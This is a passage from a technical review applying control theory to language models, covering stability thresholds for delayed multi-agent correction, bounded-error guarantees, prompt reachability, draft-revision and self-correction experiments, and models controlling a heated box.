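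These results are exact for the assumed equation. They apply only when every agent receives equally strong verification and every influence is mutual, so they do not cover a pipeline in which one agent writes, a second checks and a third rewrites.

### Testing the model on language models

The title of Itkin's paper, first posted in June 2026, presents destabilisation as an established fact about language models. In a September revision, Itkin limits the claim to the assumed equation because of the experimental results.

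The first experiment simulated the equation with a verifier whose correction levels off at large errors. The June version reported that oscillation began about 2% above the predicted limit for delays of one, two and three rounds. The simulation didn't include a language model, so it tests the linear approximation but not how agents behave.

Language models did take part in debates on eight questions with known numerical answers. In each round, the harness calculated a suggestion for every agent:

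suggestion = current estimate − α × (estimate ℓ rounds earlier − true value).

The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. With α = 0.5, an agent that followed the suggestion exactly would be stable at a lag of zero, where the stability limit on α is 2, and unstable at a lag of five, where the limit is about 0.285. Itkin measured variability as the standard deviation of the signed error, scaled for each question. For Qwen3.6-35B, it rose from 0.055 at the short lag to 0.265 at the long one, with an increase on all eight questions. Four other models showed the same pattern, and all five results remained statistically significant after correction for testing six models. Variability also rose for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). At the long lag, the error took both clearly positive and clearly negative values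 in at least 96% of runs for the five models and 58% for Mistral-Nemo. At the short lag, this happened in at most 4% of runs.

The separation is large, but code outside the models supplied both the gain and the delay. The experiment therefore shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction and that a harness sending outdated advice can make a group's estimates swing, but not that a model checking facts would correct others in proportion to their errors. The comparison was also exploratory. The original plan counted only runs in which the estimates moved enough, which leaves five to seven questions for four of the models and no short-lag runs for the other two. Each run had only 22 recorded states, too few to distinguish a lasting oscillation from a slow transient.

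The revision also corrects a counting mistake. The runs labelled with delays of one and six rounds had used lags of zero and five. The difference matters because the loop is stable for gains below 2 at a lag of zero, but only below 1 at a lag of one. The June version had wrongly excluded a gain of 1.5 at the shortest delay from the stable cases, although the ideal loop settles there, with an error that changes sign and shrinks each round. The same mistake spoiled an attempt to identify the loop from its logs, because the "current" and "delayed" errors are identical at a lag of zero.

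The June version claimed that the oscillation disappears for factual questions because a distance from the truth cannot fall below zero. Itkin now gives a counterexample in which the distance repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. It uses a delay of one round, a constant push of 1, and a correction equal to the old distance but capped at 2. Factual answers may need another kind of model anyway, such as one with two states, right and wrong, and a rate for switching in each direction.

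A larger study compared lags of zero and five on 400 new factual questions. Three agents debated with four peers that always gave a wrong answer, while another copy of the same model acted as verifier. The outcome was how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated over the last 24 of 48 recorded states. The study could not determine even the direction of the effect, mainly because the agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how the abstentions are filled in, the average change in fluctuation lies anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21 for one set of questions and from −0.14 to 0.13 for the other, on a measure that cannot change by more than 0.5. When a later analysis treated abstention as a separate category, the fluctuation in wrong answers rose by less than 0.003 on average in both sets, with intervals that included zero. This analysis gives no sign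 of a large effect, but it covers only one model and was not the planned test.

### Bounded errors and bounded deviations

Itkin's threshold requires a known correction rule. Another approach leaves the agent's rule open and asks only for a limit on how wrong the agent can be. A system has input-to-state stability if a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation:

|x(t)| ≤ F(|x(0)|, t) + G(D).

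Here |x(t)| is the distance from the target and D is the largest disturbance so far. F is the effect of the starting error and fades with time. G grows with D and is zero when D is zero.

In the undelayed draft loop, suppose that each edit can miss the rule "k times the error" by up to W words. Then

|e(t)| ≤ |1 − k|^t |e(0)| + W / (1 − |1 − k|).

With a gain of 0.5 and misses of up to 10 words, the draft ends up within 20 words of its target. With a gain of 0.1, the guarantee weakens to 100 words because the agent corrects old misses more slowly. Adding a delay of one edit at a gain of 0.5 raises the worst case from 20 words to about 33.

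The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this idea to language models that supervise conventional controllers. The model chooses parameters such as targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and a fast controller with proven stability runs the plant in between. The model's error is the difference between the parameters it chose and the ideal ones. If the controller's action changes by at most L per unit of parameter error, an error of size ε disturbs the plant by at most Lε, and the deviation stays bounded. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" because each application has to supply its own assumptions.

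The hardest assumption to satisfy is the bound on the model's error. Du and Chan conclude that no method yet provides one in the form the template needs. A model can be confident and wrong, so its output probabilities do not show how often it is wrong. They consider conformal prediction the most direct route to a bound. It finds an error size that, say, 95% of past cases stayed within, and extends that rate to new cases of the same kind. In a feedback loop, however, the agent's actions help determine which cases come next, so new cases may not resemble past ones.

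Even a correct rate is weaker than a bound. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 decisions will exceed it. An experimenter also needs to know the ideal decision to measure the error. That is easy for a word count, but people may not agree on which of two plans is ideal.

A filter can provide the bound instead, by rejecting or clipping any proposal outside a permitted range. The guarantee then comes from the filter, so it holds however badly the model behaves. But clipping can cause integrator windup in any part of the loop that adds up past errors.

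The template also assumes a fast inner controller that is stable on its own. The draft loop has no inner controller because the language model itself is the controller. For such systems, Du and Chan find only weak or purely empirical guarantees.

### Agents that can change the controller

An agent may also have the authority to alter the control system while it runs. Eslami and Yu call this authority agency and divide it into five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it.

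| Level | What the agent may change | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | the rule stays fixed |
| 2 | its parameters and memory | the rule varies over time |
| 3 | which tool or controller is active | the loop switches between rules |
| 4 | how the parts of the workflow connect | the structure and its delays change |
| 5 | the goal | the target itself moves |

Control theory has a stability condition for each of these effects alone. Eslami and Yu prove one for all of them together. With the symbols simplified, it is

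γ > A + C + D + ln(ν_s)/T_s + ln(ν_w)/T_w.

On the left, γ is the rate at which the loop would settle if nothing changed. A, C and D are the penalties for changing parameters, changing goals and delay. In the proof, the function V measures the distance from the target, and it may jump when the agent switches controllers or rearranges the workflow. V can grow by at most a factor of ν_s at each switch and ν_w at each rearrangement. T_s is the average time between switches, and T_w is the average time between rearrangements.

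All of these powers reduce the same margin, which the two researchers describe as a stability budget. Suppose γ is 1 per minute, parameter changes subtract 0.3 from it, delay subtracts 0.2, and each switch can double V. The remaining 0.5 has to exceed ln(2)/T_s, so switches must be at least 1.4 minutes apart on average. Without the parameter changes and the delay, 0.7 minutes would be enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that exceeds its budget may still be stable. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for a language model. A supervisory program can enforce some of them, for example by blocking a switch that comes too soon, but someone still has to find out how fast the loop settles and how much each switch can set it back.

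Eslami and Yu's simulations add little evidence about language models. In one, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, supplied only the threshold of 0.55 at which the system switches from one stable controller to another. They report rapid switching and instability, but their printed equations do not produce that result. From their starting point, the monitored value falls below 0.55 after about 0.18 time units and later rises only to about 0.15, so the system switches once and then settles. Switching between stable controllers can cause instability, but this example does not demonstrate it.

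The other simulation, which involved no language model, alternated between direct control and a pipeline with extra internal states. The system's state grew more when each arrangement stayed active for eight steps than for one, so slower switching does not always help. The theorem assumes that every arrangement settles by itself, and when one does not, staying in it longer lets the state grow more.

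### Reachability and controllability of prompts

A controller cannot hold a system at a target the system cannot reach. When the plant is a language model and the control input is a prompt, it is not obvious which outputs are reachable. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gave early formal definitions of reachability and controllability. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it. The model is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text.

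They tested this with Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikipedia. An optimisation algorithm searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens (words or word fragments) that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. It succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model itself rated most likely. For targets drawn evenly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time. A failed search does not prove that a target is unreachable, so these rates are lower bounds on the share of targets that can be reached. The results cover only a single token, and Bhargava and colleagues left the stability of longer generation as an open problem.

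Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend the question to whole conversations. They divide a measured property of the output into N ranges and sample many conversations. To find every range that occurs with a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples m must be at least N and satisfy

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

For 10 ranges, p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, 104 conversations are enough. This number can be calculated without knowing how the model works. One can estimate the controllable set by repeating the sampling from many opening prompts and keeping only the ranges reached from every prompt. The result applies only to the chosen distribution of requests and opening prompts.

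In the main test, a user asked for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user reported the level requested and the level produced. Without worked examples in the first request, none of the three small models tested could cover the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of opening prompts, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The formality of the stories often overshot the requested level instead of converging on it, and for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B this was more visible with the examples than without them.

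The two findings are compatible, because controllability depends on which inputs are available and stability depends on the rule that chooses among them. If a draft's length changes by exactly the number of words requested, the length is controllable, since one correct edit reaches any target. But if the agent always requests 2.5 times the number of missing words, the length will still diverge. A model that writes with the same formality whatever the request is steady but can reach only one level of formality.

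Explaining the overshoot would require the gain and delay of the conversation, which Cheng and colleagues did not estimate. Delayed feedback is an unlikely cause, because their feedback included the latest measured level. The trajectories would fit a model that reacts too strongly to the words "too formal", or one whose scale of formality differs from the scoring program's. Reporting only half of each gap to the model could help to separate these explanations.

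## Experiments on repeated revision of text

A language model's gain is easy to measure in text revision because a program can compare the edit it requested with the edit the model made. Jiang and colleagues, whose draft-length loop is the running example so far, tested 19 models on that task and two related ones. In other experiments, the model receives only a request to check its answer or improve its text, with no measured error. Most failed runs with exact feedback stall, but without it a model can also spoil answers that were already right.

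### Success under exact feedback

Jiang's group wrote 480 tasks in each of three families. An exact-length task requires a text of a set length, between 10 and 500 words, that keeps a few specified words or phrases. A lexical task requires certain words to appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence. A compositional task sets the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence. After each draft, a fixed program lists every remaining violation and determines whether the draft passes, so incorrect or incomplete feedback cannot explain a failure.

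Success within eight revisions, averaged over the three families, ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven of the models passed. In most of the smaller models' names, the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
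| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Almost no first draft met an exact length target, so nearly all passes came after revision. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had passed only 32.4% of these tasks after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. In the simple loop, a gain of exactly 1 would have reached the target in one revision.

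Neither size nor general ability predicts how the models rank. Llama 3.1 8B did better on exact length than a Qwen model four times as large. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 percentage points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22.5 points lower on lexical tasks.

Better first drafts do not explain the gaps between models either. Jiang's group gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models the same starting drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama completed 76% to 85% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the drafts, and the others completed 8% to 34%. Llama did somewhat better with the other models' drafts than with its own, though the difference could be due to chance.

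Results also depend on how the harness formats and words its messages. Llama 3.1 8B passed 79.0% of the exact-length tasks when the prompts followed its own chat format and 47.7% when they used a plain-text format. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, its success rate ranged from 65.0% to 83.3% depending on the wording of the feedback. Turning on random sampling had little effect, with rates of 81.7% to 86.7% in three repetitions. An engineer who changes the message format would therefore have to measure the model's response again.

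### What the response curves show

In the frozen-draft test, all ten models had a rank correlation above 0.85 between their curve from the first 24 texts and their curve from the 48 new texts. The response patterns are therefore reproducible, but rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it does not show that the edits were accurate. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, had a correlation of 1.000, although its median edit was zero for nine of the twelve requests.

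That model has a wide dead zone, from requests to remove 10 words to requests to add 20. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, barely responded to a range of requests for cuts. Qwen3 32B could cut too much but added too little, so no single gain describes it. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to exact correction in both directions.

Jiang's group also counted how often an edit went in the right direction and how often it increased the error. An edit in the right direction increases the error only if it is more than twice the requested size, which corresponds to a gain above 2 in the simple loop. Their rates for four models on the 48 new texts can therefore be split into four groups, shown here as percentages of edits.

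| Model | No change in length | Wrong direction | Right direction, up to twice the request | Right direction, more than twice the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.2 | 23.1 | 2.6 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | 4.1 | 73.1 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 35.9 | 25.0 | 16.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 49.8 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 11.4 |

Instruction tuning nearly eliminated edits in the wrong direction for both models. It also removed most of Llama's dead zone, whereas the tuned Qwen model left the length unchanged in half of all cases. The last column shows overshoot in the engineering sense, but it is a lower bound because it excludes edits between one and two times the request, which also pass the target. But half of the requests were for five words or fewer, so many of these overshoots may have been small.

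Jiang's group tested whether a dead zone occurs because the model has no usable information about the error. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations just before it starts to write. For the base Llama model, a probe identified whether the draft was too long or too short in 90% of new cases. On a separate set of similar drafts, the same model edited in the right direction only 25% of the time. The activations contained the sign of the error, so at least part of the failure is in turning that information into an edit. Probes cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect.

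The curves are less useful for predicting edits in a running loop. Across nine models, using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average error in predicted edits by 11%, and most of that gain came from two models. For Qwen3 1.7B, the individual curve reduced the error by 8.7 words, mainly because this model hardly changes its drafts and the shared curve predicts larger edits. For the base Llama model, it reduced the error by 6.0 words, but the remaining error was 83 words. The average reduction for the other seven models was about a third of a word. The individual curve worked most clearly for Gemma, where its error was 8.5 words, compared with 11.4 for the shared curve and 15.3 for a forecast of no change.

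Gemma passed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, although its median edit was close to the request. A draft had to match the target to the word and keep the required phrases, so passing also depended on how widely the edits spread around their median and on how the model behaved once its earlier attempts were in the transcript.

### How failed runs end

Of the 27,359 complete runs, 12,170 failed. Jiang's group sorted the failures by whether the model had produced exactly the same draft more than once. A run ends in a fixed point if its last three drafts are identical. It ends in a cycle if its last drafts are the same block of two, three or four drafts twice in a row, and the drafts in the block are not all identical.

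| Task family | Failed runs | Fixed point | Cycle | Other repeats | No repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 55.4% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 48.9% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 71.2% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Fixed points outnumber cycles by about five to one, so stalling is a much more common fault than cycling. Cycles also need not oscillate around the target. For example, a model with a target of 1,000 words may alternate between drafts of 930 and 950 words without ever overshooting.

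A dead zone would produce this kind of stall. Once the error falls inside it, the model returns a draft of the same length, so the checker repeats its report and the error persists. The models that made many revisions without changing the word count also tended to repeat drafts early. On exact-length tasks, about 66% of the first four revisions by Qwen3 30B-A3B reproduced an earlier failed draft, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern suggests a dead zone, but a model can change the text without changing the word count, and it may also repeat a draft because it copies from its transcript.

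Among exact-length runs still unfinished after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower if every revision had been a repeat than if none had. This estimate adjusts for the size of the current error and several other features of the run. It is only an association, and experiments that remove the earlier dialogue have not reliably turned failures into successes.

Further revisions helped some models, but most of the failed runs still did not succeed. Jiang's group continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, 113 did not, and 19 filled the model's context window. Ten of the twelve successes came from the 24 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, which had still been improving at the eighth revision. Among the 650 exact-length failures of the seven models accessed through providers' APIs, 90% ended at the smallest length error of the run. This is consistent with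 stalling, although it does not rule out earlier swings.

These percentages cover only failed tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three of its 1,440 tasks and Claude Opus 5 failed about 15, so the patterns come almost entirely from weaker models.

### Right and wrong answers as two states

The draft loop ends as soon as a draft passes, so the model cannot spoil a finished text. A model that reviews its own answer to a mathematics problem can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it gets no signal that the answer is already correct. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, describes this process with two states, correct and incorrect. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability c, the error-correction rate, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability i, the error-introduction rate.

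If p(t) is the share of correct answers after t rounds, the next round keeps a fraction 1 − i of them and adds a fraction c of the wrong ones:

p(t+1) = (1 − i) p(t) + c (1 − p(t)).

Accuracy stops changing when the gains c(1 − p) equal the losses i p. This happens at the fixed point

p* = c / (c + i).

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation gives

p(t) − p* = (1 − c − i)^t × (p(0) − p*).

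This is the simple loop again, with c + i in place of the gain k and with p* as the value it approaches. Another round improves accuracy only if the gains exceed the losses, which means that

c / i > p / (1 − p),

or, equivalently, that accuracy is still below p*.

Suppose a model starts at an accuracy of 0.9 and, in each round, corrects a wrong answer with probability c = 0.1 and spoils a right one with probability i = 0.02. It is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with nine times as many right answers. The first round corrects 1% of all answers and spoils 1.8%, so accuracy falls to 0.892. Accuracy is about 0.869 after five rounds and 0.852 after ten, and it continues to fall towards c/(c + i) = 0.1/0.12, or about 0.833. Starting from 0.7, the same model would improve towards the same value.

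Accuracy can alternate around p* only if 1 − c − i is negative, meaning that c + i exceeds 1. A wrong answer is then more likely to be corrected in the next round than a right answer is to stay right. With c = 0.8 and i = 0.7, accuracy would go from 0.9 to 0.35, 0.625 and 0.488. The swings cannot grow, because neither rate can exceed 1. Individual answers may still switch back and forth while average accuracy is steady. In the first example, at an accuracy of 0.833, one answer in 60 becomes right and another one in 60 becomes wrong in every round.

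Liu and Meng call their rule a stability threshold and the error-introduction rate a stability margin. But the loop in the example is stable in the engineering sense, because it settles smoothly, even though it settles at a lower accuracy than it started with. Their rule marks the point where another round would leave accuracy unchanged, and doesn't indicate whether the loop would oscillate or diverge.

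### Measured rates of repair and damage

Liu and Meng tested several models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. Self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6. It did not change o4-mini's accuracy, and it lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and several other models. Every model that did not get worse had an error-introduction rate below 0.5%.

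The break-even rule explains why the limit is so low. At an accuracy of 0.95, a model has 19 right answers for each wrong one, so an error-introduction rate of 0.5% requires a correction rate of 9.5% to compensate. The 0.5% limit is therefore specific to these models and tests, and it should be higher for models that start with more wrong answers.

Liu and Meng also reduced the error-introduction rate of GPT-4o-mini from 2% to zero with a "verify-first" prompt, which puts checking the answer before revising it. Accuracy then rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. Models that were already below the limit hardly changed, as the two-state model predicts. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because only the prompt differed. A rate of 2% can remove at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The gain with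 the new prompt was small because accuracy can rise only if c is well above zero.

Total scores before and after revision are not enough to calculate how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows this with results that Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4, which went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. To calculate both rates, an evaluator has to record each answer before and after the revision.

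In an experiment by Reitich, one model saw another's worked solutions before solving 500 arithmetic problems again. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Reitich concludes that these rates describe the whole arrangement of task, prompt, input and model. The sum of the repair rate c and the spoiling rate i was 0.67 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, too low for accuracy to rise and fall alternately if the step were repeated with the same rates.

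### Whether the rates stay constant

The forecast for many rounds assumes that c and i never change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation before Liu and Meng and tested this assumption. They estimated the two rates from one round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of questions. They report a close match. Because the factor 1 − c − i was between 0 and 1, accuracy approached the predicted limit from one side without alternating around it.

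Their set-up favours constant rates because the model saw only its latest answer, so each round on a single question repeated the same experiment. Across many questions, the rates can still drift. If half of the wrong answers are easy to repair and the other half are impossible, the easy ones disappear first and c falls. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5, which solved 66% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, repaired its own errors at 1.6 times the rate of a more accurate model. One possible reason is that the errors a better model still makes are harder to repair.

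The error-introduction rate can also drift. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising correct answers the longer those answers stayed in the loop. A rate measured in the first round would then underestimate the rate in later rounds.

The results of Jiang and colleagues can also be used to check whether c is constant. Because their loop stops at the first success, i is zero, and a constant c would eventually take every model to 100%. Llama 3.1 8B passed 33.3% of the lexical tasks with its first draft and 40.2% after one revision, so it repaired about 10% of the failures. At that rate it would have passed 72% after eight revisions, but it passed only 50.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol deviated in the opposite direction on exact length, repairing 29% of the remaining failures in the first revision and 75% in the fourth.

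The two-state model ignores the size of the error, so a draft that is 3 words too long counts the same as one that is 300 words too long. It therefore can't represent revisions that each bring a draft closer to its target, where the chance of success rises each round, or a language model stuck in a dead zone, where the chance falls to nearly zero. The two-state model is better suited to questions with a single right answer than to drafts with a measurable distance from the goal.

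### What CyberCorrect counts as overshoot and oscillation

In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) directly report how often self-correction overshoots and oscillates. They built a loop around GPT-4 that estimates how wrong an answer is, requests a specific repair and stops after at most three rounds. On 440 reasoning tasks, the loop reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 58.4% without correction and 73.6% for the best earlier method they tested. They report that it overshot on 8.2% of tasks and oscillated on 3.6%, versus 22.7% and 14.5% for a plain request to reconsider.

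Both rates depend on definitions that differ from the engineering ones. CyberCorrect has no access to the correct answer while it runs. It calculates a severity score between 0 and 1:

severity = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × failed logic check.

Disagreement is the share of five sampled solutions that differ from the majority answer. Doubt is 1 minus the model's lowest stated confidence in any step. The last term counts in full if the model marks any step as not following from the one before. A task counts as an overshoot if its severity rises by more than 0.1 in any round.

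Severity is unsigned, unlike the error in a draft's length, so it cannot fall below its target of zero. A rise in severity means the estimated error has grown, which could be due to a correction in the wrong direction or to noise. True overshoot might not show up in the score. If a draft goes from 100 words too short to 50 too long, it has passed its target length, but a score based on the size of the error would improve.

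Noise alone can also raise severity by more than 0.1. Severity increases by 0.16 if two more of the five sampled solutions disagree with the majority, and by 0.25 if the logic check's verdict changes. Either can happen while the answer stays the same. To find out how often a correction makes an answer worse, an evaluator would need to measure the error-introduction rate against the known answers.

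CyberCorrect's oscillation rate is the share of tasks in which the final answer matches the answer from two rounds earlier but differs from the one in between. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "oscillation", but a single return to an earlier answer is enough to count, and three rounds allow at most two returns. A single return can easily happen by chance, since a model that answered a yes-or-no question at random each time would produce this pattern in a quarter of all sequences of three answers, with no feedback involved.

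When severity rises by more than 0.1, CyberCorrect goes back to the previous version. Wu, Liu and Shu compare this to protection against integrator windup, but their controller keeps no running sum of past errors that could wind up. The rollback is still useful, because accuracy fell by 2.7 points without it, as measured against the known answers rather than the severity score. The drop in the overshoot rate is weaker evidence, because the rollback uses the same score and threshold that define an overshoot.

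### Rewriting without an error signal

Repeatedly revised text can also settle, alternate between versions or keep changing when there is no target and no error to correct. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to polish 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times in a row. Each request contained the latest version and the paper's title, but no score or list of faults. At temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, the model eventually returned every abstract unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, it did so for 94% of the abstracts, after an average of 4.7 rounds.

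The average size of the edits at the default temperature followed the curve

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

where Δ is the share of characters that changed. Apart from the small constant, each edit was about 40% as large as the one before. In the simple loop, a gain of 0.6 would produce the same decline, but so would a gain of 1.4 with alternating signs, because an edit distance does not record direction. Neither number would be a real gain, since no one defined an error.

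With random sampling, a text can go unchanged for a round and then change again. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had at least one unchanged round, but only 56% were unchanged in the tenth. Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged ten of the trajectories from the temperature-0 runs and preferred the final version every time, so settling did not mean that the text had become worse. *The Mirror Loop*, an experiment with three older models and 144 sequences of requests to improve an answer, reports a less favourable result, in which the text kept getting smoother while its content stopped changing.

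Repeated paraphrasing produces a different pattern, in which the wording alternates from round to round. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models reword sentences 15 times in succession. Versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd rounds. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between "In this way" and "In this manner" at the start of a sentence, with matching changes in the rest. For six of the models in English, the average similarity between each version and the one two rounds earlier ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, where 1 means identical. The alternation continued when the researchers varied the wording of the prompt or switched between models from round to round.

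Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The model is also told to change the wording each time, whereas a model asked to polish a text can leave it alone once it finds nothing to improve. That difference would explain why one experiment produced cycles and the other fixed points. But Wang and colleagues also report two-step cycles for polishing, with a similarity of 0.86, so the instruction may not be the whole explanation. Their similarity score alone does not show whether polishing produces cycles or fixed points, because a text that never changes would also score 1.

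Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt between two runs, which both started from the same sentence about music and lasted 50 rounds. When the prompt asked for a slightly more natural wording with the same meaning, the sentence's meaning stayed within a narrow range. When it asked for a summary followed by an abstract negation, each version differed widely from the last, and the text never settled. Tacheny saw no lasting oscillation in either case. The experiment shows that a prompt can determine whether the text settles, but it used only one 8-billion-parameter model and one opening sentence, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

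If texts can repeat without any error signal, as in these experiments, repeated drafts in a failed run of the draft loop may have little to do with how the model responds to feedback. To test this, an experimenter could run the same tasks with the word counts removed from the checker's message and everything else unchanged, a comparison that Jiang's group did not report. If the drafts stalled and cycled just as often, the cause would be a general tendency to reproduce earlier text, and adjusting the gain would not fix it.

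## Experiments in which models control temperature and other running systems

A heated box or a radio network keeps changing while the model writes its reply, unlike a draft, which keeps its length until the model edits it again. The timing of each action therefore matters as well as its size. Several groups have let language models choose every action in such a loop, mostly with heaters and fans. They scored the results, but none fitted a dynamic model to a language model's actions. The prompts and replies they published still contain enough detail to rule out some simple descriptions of those actions.

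### Five models and a heated box

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026) had five models make the temperature in a 50 × 50 × 60 cm box follow a changing setpoint for about 360 minutes. Once a minute, the model read the current temperatures and the setpoint, then chose a heater level between 0 and 1 and switched a fan on or off.

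Qwen-3 14B tracked the setpoint best, with a mean absolute error of 0.086 °C. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B had mean absolute errors below 1 °C, although Mistral lagged the setpoint by 15 to 20 minutes. Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

The researchers then changed the prompt to rank minimal heater use above accuracy. Qwen-3's error barely changed, at 0.098 °C, but Mistral's rose to 6.5 °C. Mistral almost stopped heating, and once switched on the fan when the box was already 3 °C too cold. Østensen and colleagues attribute the rise in error to an inability to balance two aims. But the prompt gave priority to saving heat, so only the use of the fan was clearly a mistake.

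The study reports no repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the differences between models. In the runs without a penalty, the setpoint listed for minute 30 is 26.83 °C for the three weaker models and 26.36 °C for the other two, which suggests that the models did not all follow the same profile. The test probably took place in simulation, since the paper describes the models as receiving values from a "simulated model" and the surrounding temperature is exactly 20 °C in every state listed for the five models.

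### What the recorded actions imply

Østensen's group also recorded one reply from each model to three fixed errors, with the box at 25 °C. The table gives the heater level and whether the fan was on.

| Model | 5 °C too cold | At the setpoint | 5 °C too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.00, fan on | 0, fan on | 0, fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1.00, fan off | 0, fan on | 1.00, fan off |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10, fan off | 0, fan off | 0, fan on |
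| Qwen-3 14B | 0.80, fan off | 0, fan off | 0, fan on |
| GPT-4o | 0.80, fan off | 0, fan off | 0, fan on |

The last two rows look like proportional control, but part of that behaviour came from the prompt. It described what the heater and the fan do and included the instruction to "use smaller control values when |e| is small", where e is the error. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), an early experiment with GPT-4, used similar advice about scaling the action with the temperature difference. Measuring what the model itself contributes would require repeating the runs without that advice.

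The study's published forecasts come from a model in which full heating warms the box by about 0.255 °C per minute and the box loses no heat while the fan is off. Its temperature, like the length of a draft, therefore stays the same until the controller acts.

When the box was 5 °C too cold, Qwen-3 chose a heater level of 0.80, or 0.16 per degree. In one recorded stretch, the setpoint rose by about 0.09 °C per minute, and keeping up with it takes a heater level of 0.37. A proportional controller with a gain of 0.16 would reach that level only when the box was 2.3 °C too cold. Qwen-3's average error was 0.086 °C, so if the test box behaved like the forecasting model, Qwen-3 was not just setting the heater to 0.16 times the error.

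The written explanations suggest that the models also used the previous heater setting. In the run with a penalty on the fan, Qwen-3 raised the heater from 0.5 to 0.6 when the box was 0.17 °C too cold. With the temperature almost exactly at the setpoint, GPT-4o lowered the heater from 0.70 to 0.50, although it answered 0 to a zero error in the fixed test. These models therefore had access to at least some of their earlier actions. The study does not specify how much history they received.

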